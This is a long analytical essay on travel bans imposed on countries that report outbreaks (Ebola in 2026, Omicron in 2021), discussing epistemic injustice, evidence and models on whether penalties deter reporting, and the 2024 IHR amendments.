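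South Sudan's location explains its inclusion in the American ban better than the bulletin does. It borders Ituri, as Uganda does, and its weak health system could easily have missed its first cases, so officials were right not to treat the absence of reported cases as proof that the country was free of Ebola. But they could have paid for more testing there or asked travellers whether they had been near the Congolese border. Jordan acted only a day after the United States and left South Sudan off its list. South Sudan could not have avoided the American ban by reporting more or less, because it had no cases to report yet.

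Saudi Arabia's measures against Kenya had a firmer basis, since Kenya had confirmed cases. The entry ban also covered any other country with an active outbreak, so in principle it would stop applying to a country once its outbreak ended. Nyambura's *Kenya demands immediate review of Saudi Arabia's Ebola travel ban* reports that Kenya's health ministry still called the measures excessive. If Kenya declares its outbreak over on 23 December as planned, the Saudi government will no longer have a reason to single it out.

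### What the restrictions cost and whether they slowed Ebola

The clearest evidence of harm concerns migrant workers. Saudi Arabia sent back more than 300 Kenyan jobseekers in a single week. Qatar did not lift its restrictions on Ugandans until 27 November, three months after WHO declared the outbreak over. A government spokesperson said Ugandans recruited through licensed agencies could take up jobs in Qatar again, according to Xinhua's *Qatar lifts Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans* (2026). These accounts show that people lost work but do not measure the loss to either economy.

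Kaseya warned of much larger losses, recalling that an earlier epidemic had cost West Africa $53 billion, or 12% of its GDP. He dated that epidemic to 2018, but it ended in 2016. The figure also covers all the damage from the epidemic, so it doesn't measure the cost of travel restrictions in either outbreak. Within two weeks of the declaration, the United States had also mobilised more than $112 million to help the affected countries respond, though Kaseya complained that other donors were withdrawing their pledges.

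It is equally hard to tell whether the restrictions kept Ebola out of the countries that imposed them. Zomahoun and colleagues report no cases in the United States as of early June, but the European Union had not imposed a ban, and WHO's November update listed no European country among those with outbreaks. So few travellers were infected that both could have avoided cases by chance. Uganda's last patient had caught the virus in Congo and tested positive weeks after Uganda suspended flights, buses and boats, so those measures probably did not stop every infected traveller. They may have stopped some, but Uganda was tracing contacts at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

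Bans in distant countries could do little to slow the epidemic inside Congo, where people mostly catch the virus from the sick and the dead. The bans could even make the epidemic harder to control by discouraging foreign health workers from going there. After 13 July, an American nurse who volunteered in Beni had to plan to spend three weeks in a third country before flying home.

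## Whether punishing a report that is believed is an epistemic injustice

Governments closed their borders to southern Africa in November 2021 because they believed South Africa's report of Omicron. The US secretary of state said South Africa's openness "should serve as a model for the world", yet the United States was among the first Western countries to restrict travel from the region (Global Voices, *Colonial prejudices and vaccine nationalism drive COVID-19 African travel bans*, 2021). Because governments believed the report, it is hard to call the bans a testimonial injustice, a term Fricker reserves for prejudiced disbelief.

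A better name for what happened is penalised disclosure, in which people believe a truthful report and then act in ways that harm whoever made it. The penalty need not be deliberate. WHO's Director-General said that Botswana and South Africa were being "penalized by others for doing the right thing", according to Scoop's *Omicron and the Travel Ban Itch*, but the ministers who stopped the flights described the bans as precautions and may well have meant it. The term applies only to countries that reported something, so it excludes several of South Africa's neighbours, which lost their flights although they had detected no cases. They may have had an equally good complaint.

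There are four ways to explain why penalising disclosure is wrong: it divides burdens unfairly, it uses a person as a mere source of information, it involves believing selectively, or it pressures later speakers into silence. Only the first explanation would make the wrong unrelated to knowledge.

### An unfair share of the cost

The argument from fairness has four premises:

1. An early warning about a new variant benefits every country, including those that did nothing to produce it.
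2. The countries that received this warning protected themselves in a way that put much of the cost on the country that gave it.
3. It is unfair to benefit from someone's contribution and leave them with much of its cost when one could share that cost.
4. This unfairness does not depend on what anyone thinks of the contributor's knowledge or honesty.

If these claims are true, the bans treated South Africa unfairly without wronging its scientists as knowers. Much of the public criticism fits this argument. For example, a commentary from the Boston broadcaster GBH (2021) said that the world owed the scientists "a huge debt" and that the United States and Europe had not shown gratitude.

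Suppose a farmer tells a vet that one of his cows has a dangerous infection. The vet believes him, and officials slaughter the herd to protect other farms. If the officials don't compensate him, they have treated him unfairly, but nobody has dismissed his judgement about cattle.

A critic could object that the farmer loses his herd for telling the truth, since he might have kept it by burying the cow and saying nothing. That distinguishes his case from other kinds of unfairness, but it does not make the wrong epistemic. A factory owner who reports a chemical leak may have to pay for the clean-up, but billing her does not wrong her as a knower. The critic needs to add a claim about how such losses affect people's ability to share what they know.

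### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from sources of information, which are states of affairs that people can learn from. A guest who says that it is raining is an informant. If she says nothing but arrives with a wet umbrella, her host can still learn that it is raining by using her as a source of information, and there is nothing wrong with that. But Fricker argues that prejudiced hearers treat a speaker as merely a source, like a felled tree whose rings reveal its age.

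A critic of the travel bans could adapt this idea. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that for Fricker, treating someone as an informant means treating them as "another subject with a common purpose". The critic could argue that people who share a purpose with us should have some say in how we respond to the facts they bring. Britain announced its flight suspension on the day of South Africa's press briefing, which left little time to ask the scientists anything. On this view, ministers treated the scientists much like a source of data, rather than as people with a common purpose. This treatment resembles the division of labour that Bhakuni and Abimbola criticise in international research teams.

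The punishment is hard to call an epistemic injustice because ministers believed the scientists. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, argues that believing what someone asserts is already treating them as an informant. He contrasts this with Craig's example of a man who is always a day behind. You can learn what day it is by asking him and adding one, without believing him. No government used South Africa's genomic network this way, since they believed what its scientists reported.

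Being an informant also does not make someone an adviser. If a neighbour tells you that a bridge is closed and suggests waiting, you can believe her and take another road. Similarly, British ministers could believe the scientists in Gauteng, who knew more about Omicron than almost anyone, and still decide for themselves how to respond, because the ministers were responsible for British hospitals.

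McGlynn (2021), in *Epistemic objectification as the primary harm of testimonial injustice*, defends a broader version of Fricker's idea. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to treat a person as an object. One is using the person as a tool for one's own purposes, which is possible even while believing everything they say. This fits the travel bans better. But an employer who underpays a cleaner also uses her as a tool. The South African case differs only in that others used knowledge rather than labour, and the complaint is still that they took the benefit and left South Africa with the harm. So the broader version adds little to the argument from fairness.

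### Bad news believed and good news doubted

Critics such as Shabir Madhi say that rich countries accepted South Africa's reports of Omicron's spread in November 2021 but doubted its reports of milder illness in December. These critics can instead argue that the scientists were equally honest and skilled in both months, so officials who trusted them about spread should have trusted them about severity. If officials doubted the later reports because of prejudice, that doubt was a testimonial injustice, and any ban that continued because of it resulted partly from that injustice.

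A listener who believes a speaker on some subjects can still do her an injustice on others. In Fricker's example, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, and Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, cited by McWilliams, points out that the father believes many of the other things Marge tells him.

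The prejudice may also concern what someone says rather than who says it. Lowe (2024) therefore argues in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It* that removing prejudice against speakers would not be enough. For instance, an official might respect South African scientists but assume that any good news about an epidemic in Africa must rest on missing data.

The argument fails if it rests on the assumption that equal trust should lead to equal responses. Suppose a minister thinks that each of the two reports has an 80% chance of being right. After the first, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a fast-spreading variant is on its way. After the second, she still thinks there is a 20% chance that the variant is as dangerous as the last one. Both are reasons to take precautions. If she takes them both times, she will appear to believe only bad news, although she trusts the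 scientists equally on both reports.

Timing is a bigger problem for using this argument against the bans themselves. Governments imposed most of them within days of the announcement, before the main evidence about severity existed, so selective belief cannot explain why they began. It might help explain why some bans lasted through December.

### Testimonial smothering

In one of Kristie Dotson's examples of testimonial smothering, African American women stay silent about domestic violence because listeners may take what they say as proof that Black men are violent. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, sets out the three conditions under which Dotson says smothering typically occurs:

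- The testimony is unsafe and risky, because the audience could easily misunderstand it and form false beliefs that do harm.
- The audience has shown the speaker that it lacks the competence to understand such testimony or to notice when it has failed to.
- This incompetence comes, or seems to come, from pernicious ignorance, a harmful lack of knowledge that follows from the hearers' social position.

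South Africa did not smother its report of Omicron, so Dotson's concept of testimonial smothering could apply only to a government that saw the travel bans that followed and is deciding whether to report the next variant. That government's report would be somewhat risky in Dotson's sense. People abroad might wrongly assume that the variant arose in the country that detected it, or that it existed nowhere else, and either mistake could encourage a ban on that country alone.

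Dotson's incompetence condition is mostly unmet. The scientists who advised foreign governments understood the Omicron genomes. A minister who confused detection with origin would be an exception, and pernicious ignorance might explain his mistake. A health ministry that hid the next variant would do so because it expected other governments to understand the report and act on it. Dimie Ogoina's caution about mpox fits Dotson's concept better, because he had reason to expect disbelief.

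Several philosophers have proposed broader concepts that fit penalised disclosure more closely. Warman suggests that testimony should count as risky because of what hearers may do, as well as what they may come to believe. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, include the risk that an audience will misapply what it hears. Lee (2021), in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice*, describes people who hold back or alter their testimony because they expect trouble, even when the audience is competent and sympathetic.

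Goetze's *Anticipation, Smothering, and Education* gives the closest parallel to the travel bans. A survivor of sexual assault in Canada said an apology would have been enough for her, because she did not want to be responsible for putting another man of colour behind bars. Someone in her position may expect the police to believe her completely, yet stay silent because of what they would do next. Goetze therefore treats smothering as one form of the wider wrong that Lee describes. Bayruns García (2021), in *On Anticipatory-Epistemic Injustice and the Distinctness of Epistemic-Injustice Phenomena*, doubts that smothering and the wider wrong are distinct, but thinks distinctness should not be the main test of a concept's usefulness.

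These broader accounts need some limit, or a factory owner who hides a leak to avoid a fine would count as a victim of injustice. Lee and Goetze supply one by requiring that the speaker's fear result from marginalisation, and McWilliams (2024) sets a similar limit in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*. In Goetze's example of a class discussion on abortion, a conservative student who fears criticism suffers no epistemic injustice, but a woman who hides her own abortion for fear of sexist attacks may.

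This requirement is hard to apply to states. A health minister is powerful at home, and the hotel cleaners who would lose their jobs have no say in whether the minister reports. Perrine does not impose this requirement. On his account, people suffer testimonial injustice whenever something interferes in an important way with their capacity to give knowledge, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. But he admits that he has no test for which interferences are important, so one would still have to decide which harms a reporter should have to accept, and that is largely a question of fairness.

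After the Omicron travel bans, some South Africans argued for saying less. African Arguments' *Rich countries can't feign shock if the next variant goes undetected* quotes one who thought the country should have found out what it was dealing with before telling the world. The article calls the idea unethical but says many South Africans understandably shared it.

However, a country's incentive to stay silent may be smaller than the damage from a travel ban. Suppose a country expects to lose £100 million if it reports a variant, and £80 million if it waits for someone else to find it in a traveller. It may be unfair for the country to bear the £100 million loss, but only the £20 million difference is a reason to stay silent. Silence about Omicron would not have protected South Africa for long, because scientists had already found the variant in a traveller in Hong Kong.

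### Three invented cases

Real travel bans may involve several wrongs at once, but invented cases can separate them:

- **Denmark** reports a new variant. Other governments believe everything its scientists say and consult them, but still stop flights for a month. Nobody compensates Denmark.
- **Malawi** reports a variant and loses its flights too. Other governments do not ask its scientists for advice, but they have promised in advance to cover every loss, and they pay within a week.
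- **Botswana** reports a deadly variant. Other governments stop flights against its scientists' advice and pay nothing. The ban keeps the variant out until a vaccine is ready and saves a million lives.

| Explanation of the wrong | Denmark | Malawi | Botswana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair share of the cost | Wronged | Not wronged | Wronged |
| Use as a mere source | Not wronged | Wronged | Wronged, if ignoring advice is enough |
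| Selective belief | Not wronged | Wronged only if prejudice made others doubt its good news | Wronged only if prejudice made others doubt its good news |
| Silencing through fear of a penalty | Not wronged, because it is not marginalised | Not wronged, if it trusts the promise | Wronged, if it hides the next variant |

Denmark has a reasonable complaint, since it suffered losses for giving a warning that protected everyone else. Only the argument from fairness explains why the complaint is reasonable, unless one adopts Perrine's account and the losses make Denmark slower to report next time. Fairness can also explain why South Africa's complaint was more serious than Denmark's would be, because the same loss does more harm in a poorer country.

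If Malawi's scientists still have a complaint after the payment, it must be about how others treated them as knowers. If ministers rejected good data on severity because they assumed that African hospitals could not count their patients, that would be a testimonial injustice, and the money would not remedy it. But if ministers believed all the data and only failed to ask for advice, the scientists can complain at most of discourtesy. This counts against the argument about sources and informants.

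The travel ban on Botswana was justified, but Botswana still has a claim against those who imposed it. Its claim is even stronger than Denmark's, because other countries gained more at Botswana's expense. A government can therefore have good evidence for a travel ban and still owe something to the country that gave the warning.

### Different remedies for different wrongs

According to Perrine, Dotson holds that different types of epistemic injustice need different solutions. If officials disbelieve good evidence out of prejudice, they need to change how they judge it, for instance by having reviewers assess a study of severity without knowing its country of origin. That might have helped officials judge South Africa's hospital data more fairly in December 2021, but it would not have prevented the loss of hotel bookings in November, because ministers already believed the report.

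The remedy for penalised disclosure is to change incentives, for example through compensation or limits on how long a ban can last. Those changes would not have persuaded Boris Johnson to give the hospital data any weight.

Mistaking penalised disclosure for disbelief could make the penalty worse. A government that learns to trust African laboratories will act on their warnings sooner, and if it usually acts by stopping flights, the reporting country will lose its flights sooner. WHO treated the Omicron bans as a problem of incentives. Its early guidance, quoted by Peoples Dispatch, warned that travel bans could discourage countries from reporting and sharing genetic sequences. That warning could be correct even if no official who imposed the bans was prejudiced.

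## Whether penalties lead countries to conceal outbreaks

WHO's warning assumes that expecting other countries to restrict travel or trade makes a government less likely to report an outbreak, or slower to report it. Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would put the same government through the same outbreak with and without that expectation. They have to compare different countries, or the same countries before and after the penalty changed.

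Governments have a real motive to conceal outbreaks. Mexico, where the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic began, lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring alone, according to Catherine Worsnop's *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016). But governments do not always act on this motive. South Africa reported Omicron within days of detecting it, although Britain had only recently lifted an earlier travel ban on the country.

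### Unwilling or unable to report

A country's chance of reporting an outbreak is its chance of detecting the outbreak multiplied by its chance of reporting what it has detected. Suppose one health ministry detects half of its dangerous outbreaks and reports 90% of those, while another detects 90% and reports half of those. Both report 45% of their outbreaks, so they look equally secretive from outside. If both detected every outbreak, the first would report 90% and the second only 50%. Penalties could explain why the second ministry withholds half of what it detects, but they could not, at least directly, explain why the first fails to detect half of its outbreaks.

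Countries often lack the capacity to report outbreaks promptly. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found that shortages of staff and diagnostic tests, along with difficult logistics, still delay local reports. The epidemiologists also described political and bureaucratic barriers, so the willingness of officials within a country to report also matters. Fear of the national government's reaction may deter a district official more than the risk of a travel ban deters the national government.

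*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found that outbreak reports come sooner where more people have internet access and the press is freer. This finding is consistent with both concealment and poor detection, because a local news site may publicise an outbreak that a ministry was hoping to hide, or alert the ministry to one it had missed.

A country's inability to detect outbreaks can also result from a choice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) argues that a country with little incentive to report will not run its surveillance well. A government that never pays for a laboratory has no results to conceal, so a study that counts all weak surveillance as inability will understate the effect of penalties.

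### Meningitis reports and the pilgrimage to Mecca

The most direct test comes from two changes in what African governments stood to lose or gain by reporting meningitis. In 1987 the disease broke out during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988 Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

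The second change was a reward for reporting. In 1996, after a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa, WHO set up the International Coordinating Group (ICG), which supplied subsidised vaccines. To get them, a country had to report data showing that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues used the meningitis case counts that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. They counted a country as reporting in a given year if it reported any cases. For each year from 1980, they recorded whether each country had started reporting (+1), stopped (−1) or stayed the same (0). The average of these scores is the net share of countries that started reporting that year. They compared this average under the Hajj rules (1989–1995) and under the vaccine programme (1997–2002) with the average before 1988, leaving out the years when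 the policies changed.

Wars, budget cuts and changes at WHO could also have affected reporting. The researchers therefore did the same calculation for measles, which neither policy covered, and subtracted any change they found there. The table gives the results in percentage points of countries per year, with standard errors in brackets:

| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
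|---|---|---|---|
| Hajj vaccination rules, 1989–1995 | −5.0 (1.7) | −1.6 (1.3) | −3.4 (2.1) |
| Vaccines in return for reports, 1997–2002 | +6.2 (1.8) | −0.4 (1.0) | +6.6 (2.0) |

Under the Hajj rules, a net total of about 5% of the countries stopped reporting each year, or about 19 of the 54 over seven years. Once reports brought vaccines, about 6% started reporting each year, or about 20 countries over six years. The evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the penalty reduced it. With measles as the control, the fall in reporting shrinks by a third and is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, while the rise becomes slightly larger.

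The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the Hajj rules, which suggests that the countries that stopped reporting had few cases to begin with. To check this, the researchers separated the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of large epidemics, from the rest. Reporting fell sharply outside the belt and much less inside it. Their explanation is that Saudi officials might believe that a country with a handful of past cases now had none, but would not believe it of one that used to report thousands.

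Another possible explanation is that the vaccine might have prevented outbreaks, leaving less to report. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that countries with many cases should then have stopped reporting too. This reply is fairly weak, because a country that goes from 1,000 cases to 500 still counts as reporting, while one that goes from five to none does not. But a loosely enforced vaccination rule that applied only to pilgrims is unlikely to have eliminated meningitis from whole countries.

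A more serious problem is that meningitis epidemics in the region return every 5 to 12 years, and each policy followed one. The number of countries with any cases might therefore have fallen after 1987 and risen around 1996 regardless of the policies. This cycle could explain much of the fall, but it explains the rise less well, since the number of reporting countries kept growing, on average, until 2002. WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccine programme. That should have increased reporting most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it.

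The researchers caution that their observational study cannot prove causation. Even if they are right about the cause, the penalty they studied was mild compared with a travel ban, and a harsher one might deter more governments from reporting. But governments could hide a small outbreak more easily in 1990 than they can now, partly because WHO could not yet publish anything without their consent.

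### Delays from 1996 to 2014

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, used data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks of many diseases between 1996 and 2014 to test whether delays came from unwillingness to report or inability to do so. She found that both led to delays. Delays were longer in countries with more exposure to trade and more domestic political opposition, according to a passage from the study quoted in BASIS Independent's *Week 11* (2025), a school student's project blog.

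The finding about trade fits the idea that penalties matter, because a country that depends on foreign customers loses more when they stay away. Poor laboratories cannot easily explain it unless trading countries have worse ones. The finding about opposition suggests that governments also fear their own voters. A government may hide an outbreak from them even when no foreign country would react, so a promise to keep borders open would not make it more honest.

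A study of reporting delays can include only outbreaks that eventually came to light. If fear of penalties keeps some outbreaks secret for good, the study will omit them and may understate how much penalties encourage concealment.

### When a report leads to restrictions

Penalties can deter reporting only if governments expect them, and governments can learn what to expect from other countries' past behavior. In April 2009 WHO declared H1N1 an international emergency and advised against restricting trade or travel, but 47 of its 193 member states imposed restrictions anyway. Most of the 47 targeted the United States, which had one of the highest case counts, even though it had the power to retaliate.

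Worsnop argues that governments use such barriers as "political cover", to show frightened voters that they are doing something. In her data, democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose barriers and did so the fastest. She takes their speed as a sign that governments were anticipating public anger rather than responding to it.

The bargain behind the IHR is hard to keep. Before an outbreak, every government would prefer that nobody overreact, since any of them may be the next to report. Once an outbreak begins elsewhere, a government with nervous voters would rather close its border. It cannot credibly promise in advance that it won't, and the reporting country knows this. Three-quarters of states followed WHO's advice on H1N1, but the rest still caused heavy losses.

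In the West African Ebola epidemic, most penalties came months after the first report. Guinea reported its first cases in March 2014, and by the end of that month Médecins Sans Frontières was already calling the epidemic unprecedented. Yet *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that only Gambia and Bahrain imposed barriers before WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. Another 42 countries followed, starting the next day. Worsnop defines barriers broadly, including visa limits, cancelled flights and demands for medical certificates.

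Almost half of the countries that imposed barriers did so within about two weeks of WHO's declaration. Holding the number of cases constant, 1.29 more countries a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times. The numbers of cases and deaths did not predict when countries acted. A second wave of barriers came in October, just after a nurse caught the virus in Texas, so the declaration was probably not the only trigger. Worsnop could not tell whether the declaration influenced governments directly or through news coverage and public fear.

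COVID-19 followed a similar pattern. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) recorded when each country first imposed a border restriction. Countries did so most often in the days after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and after it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, even after accounting for the spread of the virus and media coverage. Japan, Jamaica, Paraguay, the United States and others cited one of these announcements as their reason, although WHO had advised against restrictions. By the end of March every state party had imposed one. WHO's advice does little to restrain a government that knows the advice but finds it politically difficult to follow, though it can help one that wants to respond sensibly and does not know how.

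These studies complicate the claim that penalties deter reporting. Guinea's report brought almost no restrictions for more than four months, and most of them came only after WHO raised the alarm. A government that learned from this would have more reason to play down how serious its first cases were, or to argue against an emergency declaration, than to hide them. With Omicron, flight suspensions began the same day, but COVID-19 was already a declared emergency, so other governments did not need WHO to tell them that a new variant might be dangerous.

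### A model of the decision to report

*Empowered by Information*, a draft paper by Zoe Xincheng Ge (2025), uses a formal model to predict which countries should be most tempted to conceal outbreaks. The model has three players: the government of the country with the outbreak, WHO, and a group of powerful states such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The government and WHO can see whether the outbreak is severe, but the powerful states cannot. The government decides whether to report, then WHO decides whether to publish, and then the powerful states choose how much aid (*m*) to send and how severe a ban (*b*) to impose, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

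The powerful states' choice depends on how likely they think it is that the outbreak is severe (*μ*, which is 1 if they are certain it is) and on how closely the outbreak country is integrated with them (*α*, which runs from 0 to 1). The more integrated it is, the more its losses hurt them.

An extra unit of aid reduces the disease that reaches the powerful states, which is worth *μ* to them, and the damage that reaches them through their ties with the outbreak country, which is worth *αμ*. Its cost rises with the amount already given, at a rate *γ*. They stop when the cost of a little more aid equals its benefit, so *γm* = *μ*(1 + *α*). An extra unit of ban also keeps out disease worth *μ*, but it disrupts those ties at a cost of *α*, on top of a direct cost that rises at a rate *λ*. They stop when *λb* = *μ* − *α*, and impose no ban at all if *α* is larger than *μ*. Hence:

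- Aid: *m* = *μ*(1 + *α*) ÷ *γ*
- Bans: *b* = (*μ* − *α*) ÷ *λ*, or zero if that is negative

Integrated countries therefore get more aid and milder bans. A severe outbreak lowers a country's payoff by 1, aid offsets *m* of that loss, and a ban lowers the payoff by a further *b*. If the country reports the outbreak, its payoff is −(1 − *m*) − *b*. If it conceals the outbreak successfully, it gets neither aid nor a ban, so its payoff is −1.

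Suppose that a report makes the powerful states certain that the outbreak is severe (*μ* = 1), that *γ* = 2 and *λ* = 1, and that sending aid or imposing a ban has no fixed cost. The payoffs are then:

| Integration (*α*) | Aid (*m*) | Bans (*b*) | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from successful concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 | −1 |
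| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.3 | −1 |

A country with *α* = 0.2 does better by hiding the outbreak, and one with *α* = 0.8 does much better by reporting it. The better choice changes at *α* = 1/3, where the aid exactly makes up for the ban. In this model, then, a penalty deters reporting only if it outweighs the help that a report also brings.

### How WHO's power to publish changes the choice

Before the 2005 reform of the IHR, WHO could not publish information from unofficial sources, so it could know about an outbreak without being able to announce it. Ge recounts that in November 2002 WHO's monitoring network picked up an early sign of SARS in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government for information, but the government dismissed the request. The first global alert did not come until 12 March 2003.

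In the model, WHO publishes if the resulting aid and bans are worth more to it than the cost of overriding a government. With the numbers above, the aid and bans are always worth at least as much as the highest cost the model allows, so WHO would publish whenever it could. The old rules are therefore best treated here as a legal bar on publishing.

Once the bar is gone, the country with *α* = 0.2 can no longer get −1 by staying silent. If it conceals the outbreak, WHO publishes, the same bans follow, and the country also suffers a small loss of reputation. If that loss is 0.05, concealment yields −1.25 and reporting yields −1.2, so the country reports, though it is still worse off than when it could hide the outbreak. The reform increases reporting by isolated countries without reducing the penalty for it. A rise in reporting is therefore not evidence that other countries have begun to treat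 countries that report fairly.

Ge assumes that WHO detects every severe outbreak. If WHO sometimes misses them, the threat weakens quickly. With the same numbers, a country that conceals an outbreak avoids losing 0.2 from reporting, but loses an extra 0.25 if WHO exposes it. It will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 80%. If it lost 0.2 in reputation from exposure instead of 0.05, a chance above 50% would be enough.

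The model also unrealistically counts bans as a success for WHO because they contain disease. In practice, WHO usually advises against bans and may hesitate to publish for fear of provoking them. That hesitation would make concealment safer than the model implies.

### Whether isolated countries reported more after the reform

To test the prediction, Ge collected 2,874 reports from Disease Outbreak News, the web page where WHO announces outbreaks, and counted them by country and year from 1996 to 2019. She measured isolation by how far a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly differed from those of the United States. She asked whether reports from isolated countries had increased more after 2005 than reports from other countries.

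Greater isolation, measured by voting distance, was associated with more reports after the reform, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. For a country with the average of one report a year, each extra unit of voting distance went with about 0.15 more reports a year in the simplest comparison, and about 0.8 more in one that allowed each country its own curved trend over time. In two of the four versions that fixed each country's isolation at its pre-reform level, the result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

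Other details fit her explanation. The increase appeared for countries isolated from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not for those isolated from China or Russia. It was larger for diseases that pose a high risk to travellers, which are the most likely to provoke bans, than for vaccine-preventable diseases. During COVID-19, governments also imposed stronger travel bans on countries they were politically at odds with.

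The main weakness is that Disease Outbreak News records what WHO publishes, not what governments report. After the reform, WHO no longer needed a government's confirmation to post an item, so the number of items about isolated countries could have risen even if their governments remained as secretive as before. Ge checked for this by removing items that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. This check is reasonable, but the remaining items may include cases where a government only confirmed an outbreak that WHO was about to announce anyway.

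The reform also widened the duty to report and required countries to improve their surveillance. Ge argues that better surveillance takes time, whereas reporting rose immediately. However, she controls for health capacity only crudely, using the share of people with basic sanitation and the number of hospital beds. SARS may also have changed attitudes. East Asian governments began reporting human cases of H5N1 bird flu soon after SARS, before the new duty took legal effect. But this early reporting could also support her argument, because governments had seen WHO publish without China's approval during SARS.

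If Ge is right, fear of bans led isolated countries to hold back reports before 2005. This indirectly supports the claim that penalties deter reporting. It also suggests that the effect is weaker today for outbreaks that others would soon discover, as they would have discovered Omicron.

### Reporting since Omicron

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the Omicron travel bans on later reporting. A researcher could use the GISAID database of virus genomes to test whether the delay between collecting a sample and posting its genome grew more after November 2021 in countries under bans than in similar countries without bans.

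How quickly countries shared genomes after the Omicron travel bans would be hard to interpret as evidence about concealment. The bans delayed laboratory supplies, so even scientists who were willing to share genomes could have shared them late. Many governments also cut back testing once it was clear that Omicron was milder. Scientists can often post a genome without asking a minister, so sequence-sharing might continue as before even if official notifications slowed down.

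The individual cases since then show little sign that countries are hiding outbreaks. In April 2022 South African scientists publicly reported two new forms of Omicron, BA.4 and BA.5. In May 2026 Congo and Uganda declared their Ebola outbreaks on the same day, although they knew South Africa had been penalized.

These cases cannot settle the matter because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments hid. Ebola is also a poor test because its patients soon fall gravely ill and neighbouring countries watch for it, which makes it hard to hide. Penalties are more likely to affect whether a government reports a small cluster of an unfamiliar illness that may fade out by itself. A health ministry can tell itself that it is waiting for better evidence, which will often be true. Stored blood samples might one day show that such an outbreak occurred, but only the ministry's records could show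 that officials knew about it and why they did not report it.

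## Remedies tried in health governance

A health ministry unsure whether to report a small cluster of illness will be more willing to report it if it expects to lose little or to gain something. Governments have tried to limit the losses by law. Governments and others have also offered vaccines, scientific credit and money in return for information, and African countries have a regional agency that defends them in public.

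### Legal limits on travel bans

Nobody can enforce the conditions that Article 43 of the IHR sets for travel bans, because even arbitration needs the consent of the government that imposed the ban. The affected country could retaliate, but if South Africa had banned British tourists in 2021, it would mostly have hurt its own hotels.

Even a court with binding powers would struggle to help countries hit by travel bans. Britain's Omicron ban lasted less than three weeks, and international courts often take years to decide a case, so a ruling could only award damages long after the ban had ended. Governments would also have to write any penalty into the IHR, knowing that they might want to close their own borders in the next outbreak.

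Governments had a chance to strengthen the International Health Regulations after COVID-19. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments, and the negotiations that followed drew more than 300 submissions. Some would have reduced the discretion that Article 43 gives governments to restrict travel and trade. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. Under the revised Article 43, a country affected by restrictions can request consultations through WHO's Director-General, who may help the two sides find a solution. Both sides must keep what they share confidential unless they agree otherwise. Confidentiality may make a government more candid about its reasons for a ban, but it also spares that government embarrassment, one of the few consequences it might otherwise face. The amendments set no penalty for an unjustified ban, no limit on how long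 a ban can last and no compensation for the affected country.

They also created a committee of states to help countries carry out the Regulations. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with more power to check compliance, but the African states' weaker version largely prevailed. African countries had suffered most from the Omicron travel bans, but a body that could condemn travel bans could also condemn late reports and weak surveillance, and poorer governments may have expected to be its main targets. The amended text requires the committee to be "non-punitive". The committee's draft terms of reference describe a forum for learning and exchange, as Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) report in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*.

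The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from after December 2025, shows them in force for 184 of the 197 states parties. Nine states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. The other four, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, were still on an older version because they had rejected a 2022 change to the amendment timetable. The Netherlands had also rejected the 2024 amendments, as had Germany, but Germany was no longer on WHO's list.

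Most of the governments that rejected the amendments said they needed their parliaments' approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), the US health secretary and secretary of state, presented the rejection in their *Joint Statement* as part of a promise to "fight for Americans in the international system". The amendments came from a process that the previous US administration had started. The United States and Canada kept Ebola restrictions on Uganda after its outbreak ended in 2026, but accepting the amendments would not have obliged either country to lift them.

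### Vaccines in return for virus samples

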